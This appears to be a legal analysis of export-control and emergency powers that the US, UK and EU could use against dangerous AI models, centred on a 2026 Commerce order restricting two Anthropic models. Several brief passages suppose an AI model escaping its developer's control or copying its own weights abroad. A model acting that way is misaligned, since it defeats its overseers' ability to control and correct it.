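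Some of the disagreement was over whether to judge a model by incremental risk, meaning whether it adds to what an adversary can already do, or by capability, meaning only whether it has a sensitive ability. Hoefer (2026) draws this distinction in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. Anthropic argued from incremental risk, but Hoefer thinks the capability test deserves more respect than its critics give it, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. ECRA is closer to the incremental risk test. Its statement of policy says that unilateral controls are generally less effective on items widely available from foreign sources, and it requires Commerce to have a process for assessing whether comparable foreign items make a control ineffective. If Kimi K2.7 could do the same things as the two models, Commerce needed to explain why controlling them would still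 be effective.

### The first legal ground: emerging technology

The letter was based on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). They differ most in what triggers them.

| Part | 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1) | 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An interagency process has identified the technology as essential to national security | Unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, the military intelligence services of certain countries |
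| Thing covered | Emerging or foundational "technology" | Any item subject to the EAR |
| Person bound | Exporters in general, or one that Commerce informs | Whoever BIS informs |
| Measure allowed | Export controls, including interim ones by letter | A licence requirement for "specific" exports, reexports or transfers |
| Duration and review | No fixed end; little ordinary court review | The same |

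Section 4817 tells the president to run an interagency process that identifies emerging and foundational technologies. Commerce must then control their export, and may impose interim controls, for instance by notifying a company that it now needs a licence. Congress therefore expressly approved letters of this kind, but it is doubtful whether the steps required before sending one were taken. The process must consider how the technology is developing abroad, how controls would affect its development in the US and whether they would work, and it must include a period for public comment. Commerce has not shown that the process had identified Fable, Mythos or frontier models as a class.

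Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked about this in a letter on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They cited the wrong subsection, one about the countries and end uses that Commerce must take into account. The comment requirement is in 4817(a)(2)(C). Commerce's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act does not remove this requirement, because the requirement is part of ECRA itself.

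Commerce could reply that an interim control naturally comes before a process has finished, and that in November 2018 it asked for public comments on a list of candidate technologies that included AI. Neither reply is very convincing, because the statute allows interim controls on technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and a request for comments on AI in general did not identify anything.

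It is also unclear whether a model counts as technology. Mayer Brown writes that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology covers information necessary for the development, production or use of some item, and Lutnick did not name the item in his letter. The definition does include the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, so it was not written with AI in mind.

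The weights fit the definition of technology best, because they are information and nobody can run the model without them. If they are software instead, they look a lot like object code, since they are numbers that a computer runs and a person cannot read. The deemed export rule excludes object code, so Commerce could then stop the weights from going abroad but could not use that rule to keep them from a foreign engineer in San Francisco. Commerce would probably win the argument that the weights are technology. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself", and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* agrees that access to them is probably a release of technology. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so this argument would not justify cutting off their access.

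### Is hosted access a release?

The order is weakest as applied to ordinary users. Both of its legal grounds require an export, a reexport or a transfer, so neither covers these users if answering a prompt is none of the three.

Commerce had taken the opposite position for years. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that these opinions are still on the BIS website and that companies have relied on them widely. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that neither is potential access. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer, without seeing the weights, the architecture or the source code. Since *Loper Bright*, the weight courts give an agency's reading of a statute depends partly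 on how consistent it has been, so Commerce's long-held reading counts against the order.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but the bill was still pending on 30 June. It would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. That reading is reasonable, but the bill is weaker evidence than the advisory opinions. Legislators often pass bills to settle doubts about existing law, and a vote by one chamber in 2026 is a poor guide to what Congress meant in 2018. If the bill became law, it would remove the biggest obstacle to a future order.

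The best argument for the existing power is Rozenshtein's suggestion that some of a model's answers are themselves technology, because they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. Sending such an answer to a foreign user would then be a written exchange of technology, and Commerce would not need to prove that running a model amounts to a release. The argument would also fit biological risk, since detailed instructions for making a controlled pathogen look more like technology than almost anything else a model produces.

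Its difficulty is breadth, because most of what people ask Fable for, such as a summary of a lease, is not controlled technology. Lutnick's letter restricted the two models by name, without specifying a category of answers or a controlled item that they might help somebody build. As Rozenshtein says, a blanket ban then needs a precautionary justification, namely that Anthropic's filters are so poor that only blocking every foreign user would be enough. The favourable test results from Commerce's own researchers make that hard to argue.

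A government lawyer could also point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The lawyer could argue that if enough answers add up to a copy, access is a slow form of release. Anthropic has itself warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way. The Harvard Law Review essay counters by analogy that the EAR do not treat handing over object code as a deemed export, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

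The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because BIS expressly excluded object code and has not done the same for a model's answers. A better objection is that distillation takes an enormous number of answers. The risk of distillation could justify limiting volume or blocking suspicious accounts, but it is a poor reason to stop a Canadian programmer from sending a single prompt.

### Military intelligence as a reason for a worldwide ban

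The second ground, the military-intelligence controls, avoids some of these problems because it covers any item subject to the EAR, so Commerce does not have to show that an interagency process has identified the item. BIS created these controls in January 2021 in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities*. *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve a military-intelligence end use or end user of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or an embargoed country such as Iran or North Korea.

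The end-use definition is narrow. It covers work on munitions and certain other military items in support of a military intelligence body, so using a model to break into a power company's network hardly fits. The end-user definition is much more useful to Commerce. It includes any intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services, such as Russia's GRU, and Commerce needs to find only an unacceptable risk that the item will reach one. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record on the models' offensive abilities gives this finding some factual basis. Hoefer mentions a report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would help Commerce most under this rule, but the report comes from a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the concern with the company.

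The word "diversion" is the best reason to think a rule about these services can support a ban on every foreigner. Spies do not sign up under their own names, and a GRU officer could open an account from Paris, so a ban limited to users in Russia would catch very few spies.

But nationality is a poor filter for this danger, because an intelligence officer who can pose as French can also pose as American, and Anthropic's inability to check nationality made that especially easy. The regulation also refers to "specific exports", which is an odd way to describe every export to every foreigner in the world. The order covered British government researchers and Anthropic's own staff, and nobody suggested that they worked for Chinese or Russian military intelligence.

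Commerce then weakened its case for such a broad order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that by 26 June it had evaluated "diversion risks" and cleared a list of named users. An order that blocked high-risk accounts and let known users continue would have been much easier to defend. Judges hesitate to second-guess the executive about foreign spies, so Commerce might have kept the ban for a few weeks, but a permanent worldwide ban would probably have failed in court.

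### The customer lawsuit

Anthropic did not sue over the order, but Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. Legion is American, but its developers include Canadians who work from Canada, and its product depended on Fable. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes Legion's complaint, in which the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime.

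According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed that Commerce had exceeded its authority under ECRA. Such a claim is hard to win because ECRA rules out ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act. A challenger generally has to show that officials acted entirely outside their statute or violated the Constitution, not just that their decision was unreasonable.

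Legion also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which IEEPA, the emergency powers law, protects from control. ECRA contains the same limit, although the Harvard Law Review essay treats it as one that IEEPA has and the export regulations lack. With some exceptions, section 4813(b) forbids Commerce to control the export of items that IEEPA exempts, and section 4817 repeats the ban for emerging technology. The argument was therefore available against the June order, although it is far from clear that a court would regard a working AI model as informational material.

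Legion dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. This could easily happen again, because an order that lasts a few weeks may end before a judge rules, and a developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next release has good reason to negotiate. In practice, the government can therefore impose a short delay even with a legally doubtful letter.

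### The unenforced rule on model weights

Commerce had tried a more orderly approach in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its AI Diffusion Rule put model weights on the control list for the first time, as entry 4E091, which covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Biden had used the same general threshold for reporting. The rule also capped exports of advanced chips to many countries, but it did not cover hosted access to the models.

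As of the end of June 2026, the administration had abandoned the rule without formally rescinding it, although accounts conflict. Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office, and the Harvard Law Review essay says that BIS rescinded it in May 2025. On 13 May 2025, however, Commerce announced only that it "would rescind" the rule, as Just Security puts it. At the end of June 2026, Mayer Brown still referred to a policy of non-enforcement, which an agency cannot have for a rule it has already repealed. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, likewise described entry 4E091 as "currently not enforced".

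A future administration that wanted to keep weights out of foreign hands could still start enforcing the entry, and it could cite a published threshold, which Lutnick's letter lacked. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could also define models that worry officials by their technical features and place them in 0Y521, a holding category on the control list for items it has not yet classified. Developers would then know in advance which features might subject a model to controls. As of 17 July 2026, Commerce had not set any such standard for the industry, according to Spencer Fane.

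### Domestic use and published weights

Even a perfectly drafted order would leave large gaps. CSET's list of things export controls cannot reach includes activity that takes place entirely within the United States and involves no foreign person. For example, the controls would not apply to an American in Ohio who uses a model to plan an attack on the power grid, because that person exports nothing.

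A developer that trains a dangerous model only for its own use exports nothing either, unless foreign employees handle the weights. Frontier developers rely heavily on foreign researchers, so a letter about weights could seriously disrupt their work. Rozenshtein warns that such a letter might also exclude some of the people best able to fix the problem.

The June order stopped Americans from using Fable only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. A developer with a nationality check could respond to an identical order by blocking foreigners and still serving everyone in the US who passed the check. Building the check would be tedious, since it would have to establish immigration status as well as citizenship. Commerce may therefore be able to shut down a model worldwide only if its developer has not built such a check.

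The EAR do not cover published model weights, because they exclude unclassified technology and software that has been made "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Anthropic might have relied on this exclusion for Fable. That seems unlikely, because the public had access to a service while the weights stayed on private servers. The exclusion is perverse in effect, because a developer that guards its weights can receive an order and obey it, while one that publishes them is outside the regulations and could not recall the copies anyway.

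Commerce wrote this exclusion and has narrowed it before, for some encryption software and for files that let people print guns. It could try to narrow it again for the weights of the most dangerous models. That rule would face ECRA's protection for informational materials and the argument that code is speech, and it would help only if it were in place before the weights were published.

One set of controls applies even when the technology is public. Under section 744.6 of the EAR, a US person needs a licence to support activities such as biological weapons development anywhere in the world, whichever AI model they use. In December 2022 Congress also let BIS restrict US persons' support for foreign military, security and intelligence services in general. These controls govern what people do rather than the model itself, so they offer little protection against loss of control. If an AI agent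 copied its own weights to a server abroad, Commerce would struggle to establish who had exported them.

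## Export controls in the UK and the EU

An order like the one Anthropic received in June would need a different legal basis in the UK or the EU. Export law there controls what crosses a border and, with narrow exceptions, does not restrict foreign nationals' access to technology within the country. British ministers have very wide power to create new controls and could probably use it on AI models within a day. The EU takes months to add controls, but its member states can act faster on their own.

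### The British power to create a control

Parliament passed the Export Control Act 2002 after the Scott inquiry into arms sales to Iraq criticised ministers' almost unlimited power under a wartime act of 1939. The 2002 Act lets the Secretary of State make orders controlling exports of goods, transfers of technology and related technical assistance. It defines technology as information, including information in software, that can be used in connection with any goods or software, or with "an activity of any other kind whatsoever". Model weights plainly fit this definition, so a British minister would avoid the argument that the US Commerce Department faced over whether a model is technology.

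The Export Control Act 2002 limits the purposes for which the UK government can impose export controls. Unless it carries out an international obligation, a lasting control must fall within the Act's schedule. The schedule covers technology whose transfer or use could have consequences such as harming the national security of the UK or a friendly state, helping with weapons of mass destruction, or enabling terrorism or serious crime anywhere in the world. The Secretary of State judges whether a technology could have these consequences. A model that can break into a power grid would easily qualify. A model that might escape its developer's control could also qualify, because the national security category does not require a hostile user.

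An order that expires within 12 months does not have to satisfy the schedule. It can take effect as soon as ministers make it, but it lapses unless both Houses approve it within 40 days, not counting long recesses. In January 2010, after the BBC reported that a British company was selling non-working bomb detectors to Iraq, the government used the Act to ban their export to Iraq and Afghanistan from the following week. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) still includes such devices.

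An order can also require developers to keep records and supply information, and can make breaches punishable by up to ten years in prison. The main restraint is section 8 of the Act, which protects ordinary scientific communication and the publication of information. Ministers may interfere with these only as far as necessary, but they decide what is necessary, although a court could check that they had considered this properly. A ban on publishing the weights of a model that could help kill thousands of people would have a good chance of surviving a legal challenge.

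### The current UK list and end-use notices

The UK's current export controls are in the Export Control Order 2008 and a 2009 EU regulation on dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses. Great Britain kept the 2009 regulation after Brexit, but the current EU regulation applies in Northern Ireland, so a developer in Belfast follows different rules from one in London.

Two entries on the list come close to covering AI models. One covers software "specially designed or modified for the conduct of military offensive cyber operations". The other, 4D004, which is also on the EU list, covers software specially designed or modified to generate, command or deliver "intrusion software", which is code that gets past a computer's defences to take data or run somebody else's instructions. A general-purpose model that happens to be good at hacking is not specially designed for it. But a version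 that the developer had trained further to write attack code for security testers might well count as "modified" to generate intrusion software, in which case sending it abroad would already require a licence.

The Order covers model weights less clearly than the Act does. It defines a program as a sequence of instructions, whereas weights are numbers that a program uses. Weights may count as technology instead, but the list generally controls only "required" technology, meaning the portion "peculiarly responsible" for a controlled capability. Nobody can identify which part of a large model enables it to hack. A new order that named model weights would avoid this problem.

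For unlisted items, the government can send an exporter an end-use notice, which works much like an "is informed" letter. The notice must concern weapons of mass destruction or a military end use in an embargoed country. Since 2022 the military control has applied to China and has covered use by armed forces, police and security services. Akin Gump's *UK Introduces Sanctions End‑Use Controls* (2026) describes a parallel system that began on 13 May 2026 and covers certain goods and technology subject to sanctions. An end-use notice could stop a London developer from sending model weights to a Chinese military laboratory. It could not be used to ban exports to every foreign user, and it would not normally cover exports to a criminal gang.

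### The EU list and national controls

The EU's common control list, Annex I of Regulation 2021/821, binds every member state, but national authorities issue the licences. The Commission can update the list only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted internationally, mostly in groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. Wassenaar works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block changes. The 2025 update therefore included items that EU states had endorsed but the groups could not agree on unanimously, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*.

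An update is slow even when governments agree. The European Parliament and the Council have two months to object, and the 2026 update took from 14 September to 19 November to reach the Official Journal, according to AEB's *Check your material master*.

Article 4 of the regulation allows a national authority to require a licence for an unlisted item by informing the exporter that the item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as a part for illegally exported arms. Military use mostly means building the item into listed weapons or using it to make them, which is narrower than the British test. An exporter that knows of such a use must notify the authority. The European Commission's *Information Note* (2026) shows that sixteen member states, including Belgium only in part, also require a licence when an exporter only has grounds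 to suspect such a use. France and Germany do not, so a Paris developer with a vague suspicion about a customer can wait for the authorities to contact it.

Article 9 of the EU Dual-Use Regulation is the most promising EU provision for controlling exports of AI models. It lets a member state ban exports of unlisted dual-use items, or require a licence for them, for reasons of public security, including the prevention of terrorism. The exports need not be linked to an embargo or a weapons programme. The state must notify the Commission but does not need its approval. France used this power in February 2024, when it issued a ministerial order on quantum computers and chipmaking tools that took effect on 1 March.

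Under Article 10, another member state can then use the first state's list by telling one of its own exporters that a listed item needs a licence because of a public security concern. If France listed a class of model, Poland could stop a Polish company from exporting it even if Poland had no list of its own. But Poland would have to choose to act, and a developer could look to export from a member state that had not.

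So far, these governments appear to have controlled the hardware behind AI rather than the models. Lester (2026), in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, describes national controls from three countries:

- Spain lists quantum computers and semiconductor equipment, among other things.
- The Netherlands lists chipmaking equipment and related software and technology.
- Finland lists high-performance chips, such as the graphics processors used to train AI, and related computers and technology.

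The EU's 2025 additions to its export controls included quantum technology, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing, according to Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*. The UK planned similar controls. The Commission's September 2026 update added some advanced computing chips and chipmaking tools, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). None of the additions described in these sources controls AI models or weights.

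The Commission could propose one after its evaluation of the regulation, for which it took public comments until 15 October 2026 (European Commission, *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*). Arthur Mensch, who runs the Paris developer Mistral, raised a different concern in November, warning that European companies could lose access to the best American and Chinese models if AI comes to count as a weapon of war (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI als Kriegswaffe?*, 2026).

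### What counts as a transfer

Sending model weights abroad electronically is a transfer under British law and an export under EU law. A developer may do this just to serve customers, because running a model in an American data centre means copying the weights there. In recital 11 of the 2021 regulation, EU lawmakers suggested general licences or harmonised interpretations for transmissions "to a cloud".

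Access to a model hosted on domestic servers is harder to classify. The EU's definition of an exporter covers anyone who decides to "make available in an electronic form" software or technology to people outside the Union (European Union, *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821*, 2021). A licensing authority could argue that letting a customer in Brazil run a model makes software available there. The developer could reply, as in the US, that the customer never receives the software. The EU wording supports the authority's argument better than the American regulations do, but the developer's reading is more natural.

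Britain might also be able to control hosted access to a model as technical assistance. Under section 3 of the 2002 Act, technical assistance includes services "capable of being used" in connection with the development, production or use of goods or technology. This arguably covers hosted access to a model that writes attack code. Ministers may control assistance only alongside a corresponding control on goods or technology, so they would have to control the model's weights as well as the hosted service. The developer could still object that a service running in London is not provided "outside the United Kingdom", as the section requires. A well-drafted order would have a reasonable chance of overcoming this objection, but nobody has tested the point on AI.

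Neither system has a general equivalent of the US deemed export rule, so a Chinese engineer working in London can see controlled source code without a licence. The 2008 Order covers disclosures within the UK only in two articles on weapons of mass destruction. The 2002 Act would let ministers control other transfers within the UK where there is reason to believe the technology may be used abroad, whatever the recipient's nationality.

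The nearest EU rule covers technical assistance to a resident of a non-EU country who is temporarily in the Union. It applies only when the assistance relates to controlled items and one of the Article 4 uses. Because the rule depends on residence, it would not normally stop a foreign employee who lives in Paris from working on a model there.

Both systems exempt technology in the public domain. The 2008 Order defines this as technology available "without restriction upon further dissemination", and copyright does not count as a restriction. Imperial College London advises its researchers that material is not in the public domain if people must register for it or buy it from someone who controls the supply. By that standard, hosted models fall outside the exemption, and "open" weights that users can download only after registering may also fall outside it. HEECA (2022), an association of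 university export control staff, adds that the exemption does not apply where there are concerns about the end use, the user or the destination.

It is less clear whether the exemption covers first publication. In 2012 the Dutch government made the virologist Ron Fouchier get an export licence before sending a journal his paper on making bird flu spread between mammals. A court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set the judgment aside in 2015 without settling the issue. Imperial also warns that publishing controlled technology to avoid export controls might be a crime. Uploading controlled weights therefore may not make them exempt.

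### A cyberattack model in London or Paris

Suppose a developer in each city has a general-purpose model with strong hacking skills and wants to sell hosted access abroad and later publish the weights. The model isn't on any control list, and no authority has sent a notice.

| Step | Licence duty today | New control in London | New control in Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign staff work on the weights at home | None | Ministers, at once, but only if use abroad is likely | No general power under export law |
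| Copy the weights to servers abroad | None | Ministers, at once | French government under Article 9, probably within weeks |
| Serve foreign users from home servers | Probably none | Ministers, at once, but the legal fit is uncertain | Article 9, if hosted access counts as an export |
| Publish the weights online | None | Ministers, at once, if necessary under section 8 | Article 9, before publication |

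The developer could receive an end-use notice within hours in either city, but only for the weapons-related and military uses described above. If the developer had built a special version for attacking computers, entry 4D004 might already require a licence for the second and fourth steps.

The British government could also use licensing to make the developer improve its safeguards. It could place the weights under export control, refuse to license their transfer until the developer had run certain tests, and then license transfers to named countries. This would delay the release and attach conditions to it, much like the agreement Anthropic made in June, but with a clearer basis in statute. To prevent publication, the government would have to make the order before the developer uploaded the weights.

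### Release at home

An export control can cover publication on an ordinary website, because people abroad can download the files. Like the US controls, it cannot cover domestic sales or a developer's own use of the model, because nothing leaves the country. The 2002 Act gives no general power to order a shutdown in either case.

A Paris developer could send its weights even further before export controls applied. Most dual-use items move freely between member states, and the national lists that Lester describes apply to exports that leave the EU's customs territory. France could use Article 9 to stop the company from sending its weights to Canada but not to Germany, and nearly 450 million people live in the area the control does not cover.

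A model that copied its own weights abroad would be as difficult to handle under EU export law as under the US Commerce Department's rules. The EU definition of an exporter refers to somebody who "decides" to transmit software or make it available, and no person would have made that decision. Prosecutors could look at whether the developer had been careless, but a licence requirement works by making somebody ask for permission before exporting, which nobody would have done in this case.

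## US national emergency powers

Export controls apply only when something crosses a border or reaches a foreigner. To act more broadly, a president could declare a national emergency, which makes more than a hundred statutory powers available. The two that matter most for AI are in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934. IEEPA, the law behind most US sanctions, covers dealings in which foreigners have an interest, and presidents use it often. Section 606(c) lets the president shut down radio stations and certain electronic devices, but no president appears to have used it to shut anything down since the Second World War.

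### Declaring, renewing and ending an emergency

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, when four old emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933. Under the act, the president proclaims an emergency, sends the proclamation to Congress, publishes it in the Federal Register and specifies which statutory powers he means to use. The declaration only makes those powers available, and each has its own conditions. Separate statutes cover natural disasters and public health emergencies.

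Bullock and colleagues note that neither this act nor the Communications Act defines "national emergency". In the 2026 tariff litigation, the government argued that courts cannot review a president's declaration of an emergency, and the Supreme Court did not decide the question. A president could therefore declare an emergency over a dangerous AI model with little legal risk, and challengers would do better to contest the orders that followed.

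An emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the 90 days before the anniversary. Renewal is almost automatic. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* section list 19 consecutive yearly renewals of the Zimbabwe emergency, from 2004 to 2022. The first emergency under IEEPA, declared during the Iranian hostage crisis in 1979, is still in effect.

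The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs no presidential signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that such vetoes are unconstitutional, and Congress then amended the act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. IEEPA still contains a clause about ending emergencies by concurrent resolution, but in practice opponents need two-thirds of both Houses to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. In 2019 both Houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override the veto. An emergency declared over AI could easily continue after its cause had passed and Congress had stopped supporting it.

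### A foreign threat and a foreign interest

In their survey, Bullock and colleagues count 71 emergencies under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) was the sole or main statute used in 65 of them. IEEPA has two conditions that matter for AI. The president must identify an unusual and extraordinary threat with its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States", and the order must concern property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest".

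When both conditions hold, the president can investigate, regulate or prohibit almost any dealing in the property, "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise". Since 2001 he has also been able to block dealings during an investigation, which would help a government delay a model's release until it had tested it. He can require sworn reports on a transaction before, during or after it. The U.S. Code sets civil fines at $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

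IEEPA also suits access to hosted AI models better than the export regulations do, because officials need only show that a foreigner is buying a service, not that answering a prompt releases technology. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services, according to the Harvard Law Review.

Foreign interest is the easier condition to meet. In 2002 a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze the assets of an Illinois charity, reasoning that foreigners could have an interest in the money without legally owning it. Frontier developers have foreign customers and investors. An order about those customers would have strong legal support, but a foreigner's shareholding probably does not give the president control of every server a developer owns.

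The foreign threat is harder to establish. Spies who steal model weights would satisfy the condition, and so would a foreign group that uses an American model to attack the power grid. A misaligned model in a California laboratory would not satisfy it, at least while the model stayed there. The president also could not reuse an old emergency, because IEEPA requires a new declaration for a new threat.

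The order must also "deal with" the threat. The US Court of International Trade held in May 2025 that President Trump's tariffs over drug trafficking failed this test because they only put pressure on other governments to act. The higher courts decided the case on other grounds, but an AI developer could make a similar argument if a president cut off its foreign customers to make it accept safety tests at home.

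Published model weights cause a different problem. Massey (2025), in *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, points out that controls on transactions miss open-source software because people can use it without a transaction. IEEPA mentions "use" as well as purchases and transfers, so it could in principle cover published weights, but an order to stop using them would be very difficult to enforce against millions of people who already have them.

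### Informational materials

IEEPA does not let the president regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials", even indirectly. The exemption covers publications, films, artworks and news feeds in any format. IEEPA also exempts personal communications that transfer nothing of value.

The most useful precedent is President Trump's 2020 attempt to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, under IEEPA. Federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the ban because it would at least indirectly regulate the videos that users exchange, and Congress had to pass a separate law in 2024 to force a sale or a ban. An AI model's written answer to a reader in Canada looks quite similar to the material those judges protected.

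However, the Treasury has long read the exemption to cover only materials that already exist at the time of the transaction. A model generates its answers after the customer has subscribed, so on this reading a subscription falls outside the exemption. The model's weights do exist beforehand, but they are numbers that people cannot read like a book. Bullock and colleagues consider it unclear whether the exemption covers sending weights abroad.

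The exemption has exceptions, including one for exports that the government controls to prevent weapons proliferation or terrorism. This exception could be important for a model that helps people make pathogens. But it refers to sections of an older export law that Congress repealed in 2018, so lawyers would first have to argue about whether modern controls count. The government could probably defend limits on a commercial service more easily than a ban on publishing weights.

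### Emergencies that already affect AI

In April 2015 President Obama declared an emergency over malicious cyber activity by people substantially outside the US. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied on it to deal with foreigners who rent American computing power instead of buying chips. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 under which each cloud provider would have to:

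- verify the identity of its foreign customers, and make its foreign resellers do the same;
- report any transaction with a foreigner that could result in an advanced model with potential for malicious cyber activity.

Bullock and colleagues found this proposal much less controversial than Biden's use of the DPA. It fits IEEPA well because it concerns foreign customers and a foreign threat. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the instruction to require the training reports. But the identity checks also rest on an order that Trump signed at the end of his first term. Neither the reports nor the checks would apply to an American developer that trains a model in its own data centre.

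Executive Order 13873, from May 2019, declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' exploitation of American information and communications technology. The Commerce Department can use it to prohibit or set conditions on transactions in technology from companies under an adversary's control or jurisdiction. In 2024 the department banned the sale of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and in January 2025 it restricted Chinese and Russian software in connected cars. A ban on American businesses' use of a Chinese frontier model would be a natural next step, though the developer would raise the same objection that TikTok raised successfully. The order is much less useful against an American company. According to Harvard Law Review, it is an even weaker basis than export law for the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models, because it targets technology coming into the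 country.

Biden declared a national emergency in August 2023 over the development of AI and other sensitive technologies by countries of concern, chiefly China. The resulting limits on American investment took effect in January 2025.

President Trump declared an energy emergency on 20 January 2025, and in an April 2025 order that built on it, he attributed rising electricity demand partly to AI data centres. He wanted the country to generate more power, so this emergency helps AI companies expand. His other emergency declarations that year, over drugs, trade deficits and several countries' conduct, produced the tariffs that led to the Supreme Court case. Commerce relied on ordinary export law for its June 2026 order, so it did not need an emergency.

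Others have suggested using IEEPA for AI safety. Center for American Progress' *The White House* lists it among powers that might be used to address AI. Bullock and colleagues describe a partial licensing scheme that would require foreign companies to take safety measures before selling a model in the US, and American companies to undergo evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. Since February 2026, anyone designing such a scheme has had to take account of the tariff ruling.

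### What the tariff ruling means for "regulate"

On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The majority read the power to "regulate" imports as a power to control them or direct them by rule, which does not ordinarily include taxing them. No earlier president had read IEEPA as allowing tariffs. The government had collected more than $200 billion in emergency tariffs by the time of the ruling, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

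Justice Kagan supported this reading by counting the actions IEEPA lists. The statute combines nine verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit", with eleven kinds of dealing, such as "transfer" and "importation". Of the 99 possible actions, none raises revenue apart from the disputed tariffs. Quotas and quarantines would fit among these actions, she wrote, because they also restrict foreign transactions.

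The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) describes how the justices divided. The last column of this table applies their reasoning to AI.

| Justices | Reasoning on tariffs | Likely approach to an IEEPA order on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | The major questions doctrine requires clear words, even in an emergency | Accept a limited restriction on foreign users; demand clear words for an industry-wide scheme |
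| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | Ordinary reading is enough: regulating is not taxing | Accept restrictions that resemble past sanctions; doubt anything of a new kind |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito (dissenting) | Tariffs are one way of regulating imports | Most likely to uphold the order |

Requiring a licence to serve foreign users is much more like Kagan's other 98 actions than like a tariff, so the ruling leaves most restrictions on AI exports intact. A tax on models sold abroad would fail because "regulate" does not cover taxes and because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

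Past practice also supports the government's position. The main export control statute lapsed in 2001, and presidents used IEEPA to keep the whole system of controls on civilian technology in force until 2018. They had no comparable record of using it for tariffs.

But a developer could use another of Kagan's arguments, that the government's reading would let a president escape the careful limits in the tariff statutes just by identifying a foreign threat. ECRA likewise has its own procedure for controlling emerging technologies, and a developer could say that an IEEPA order evades it. The argument is respectable but weaker than it was for tariffs, because IEEPA explicitly mentions exports and licences.

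The Regulatory Review concludes that the major questions doctrine now looks more tenuous, but that may not help a president who wants to license the whole AI industry. The three justices who relied on the doctrine applied it with full force, and Kagan, using ordinary statutory interpretation, also considers whether Congress would be likely to delegate the power. Roberts repeated a warning from a 1952 case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

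The evaluations that Bullock and colleagues describe would count as regulation on any of these readings, but some may not meet IEEPA's requirement of a foreign threat. A test of whether a model helps foreign hackers would meet it, but a test of whether a model obeys its own developer would be harder to connect with any danger from abroad.

### Can the president close a data centre?

The president can use section 606(c) after proclaiming that the country faces war, a threat of war, a public disaster or some "other national emergency", if he considers it necessary for national security or defence. The threat need not be foreign. He may close a covered station or device and have its equipment removed, or put it under a government department's control and compensate the owner. Few American statutes give such a direct power to shut something down, but it is doubtful whether this one covers AI.

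The *1934 Communications Act* (1942) defines a station as one "equipped to engage in radio communication or radio transmission of energy". Data centres mostly send data through fibre-optic cables, so their servers would not be stations, though a satellite dish on the roof would be.

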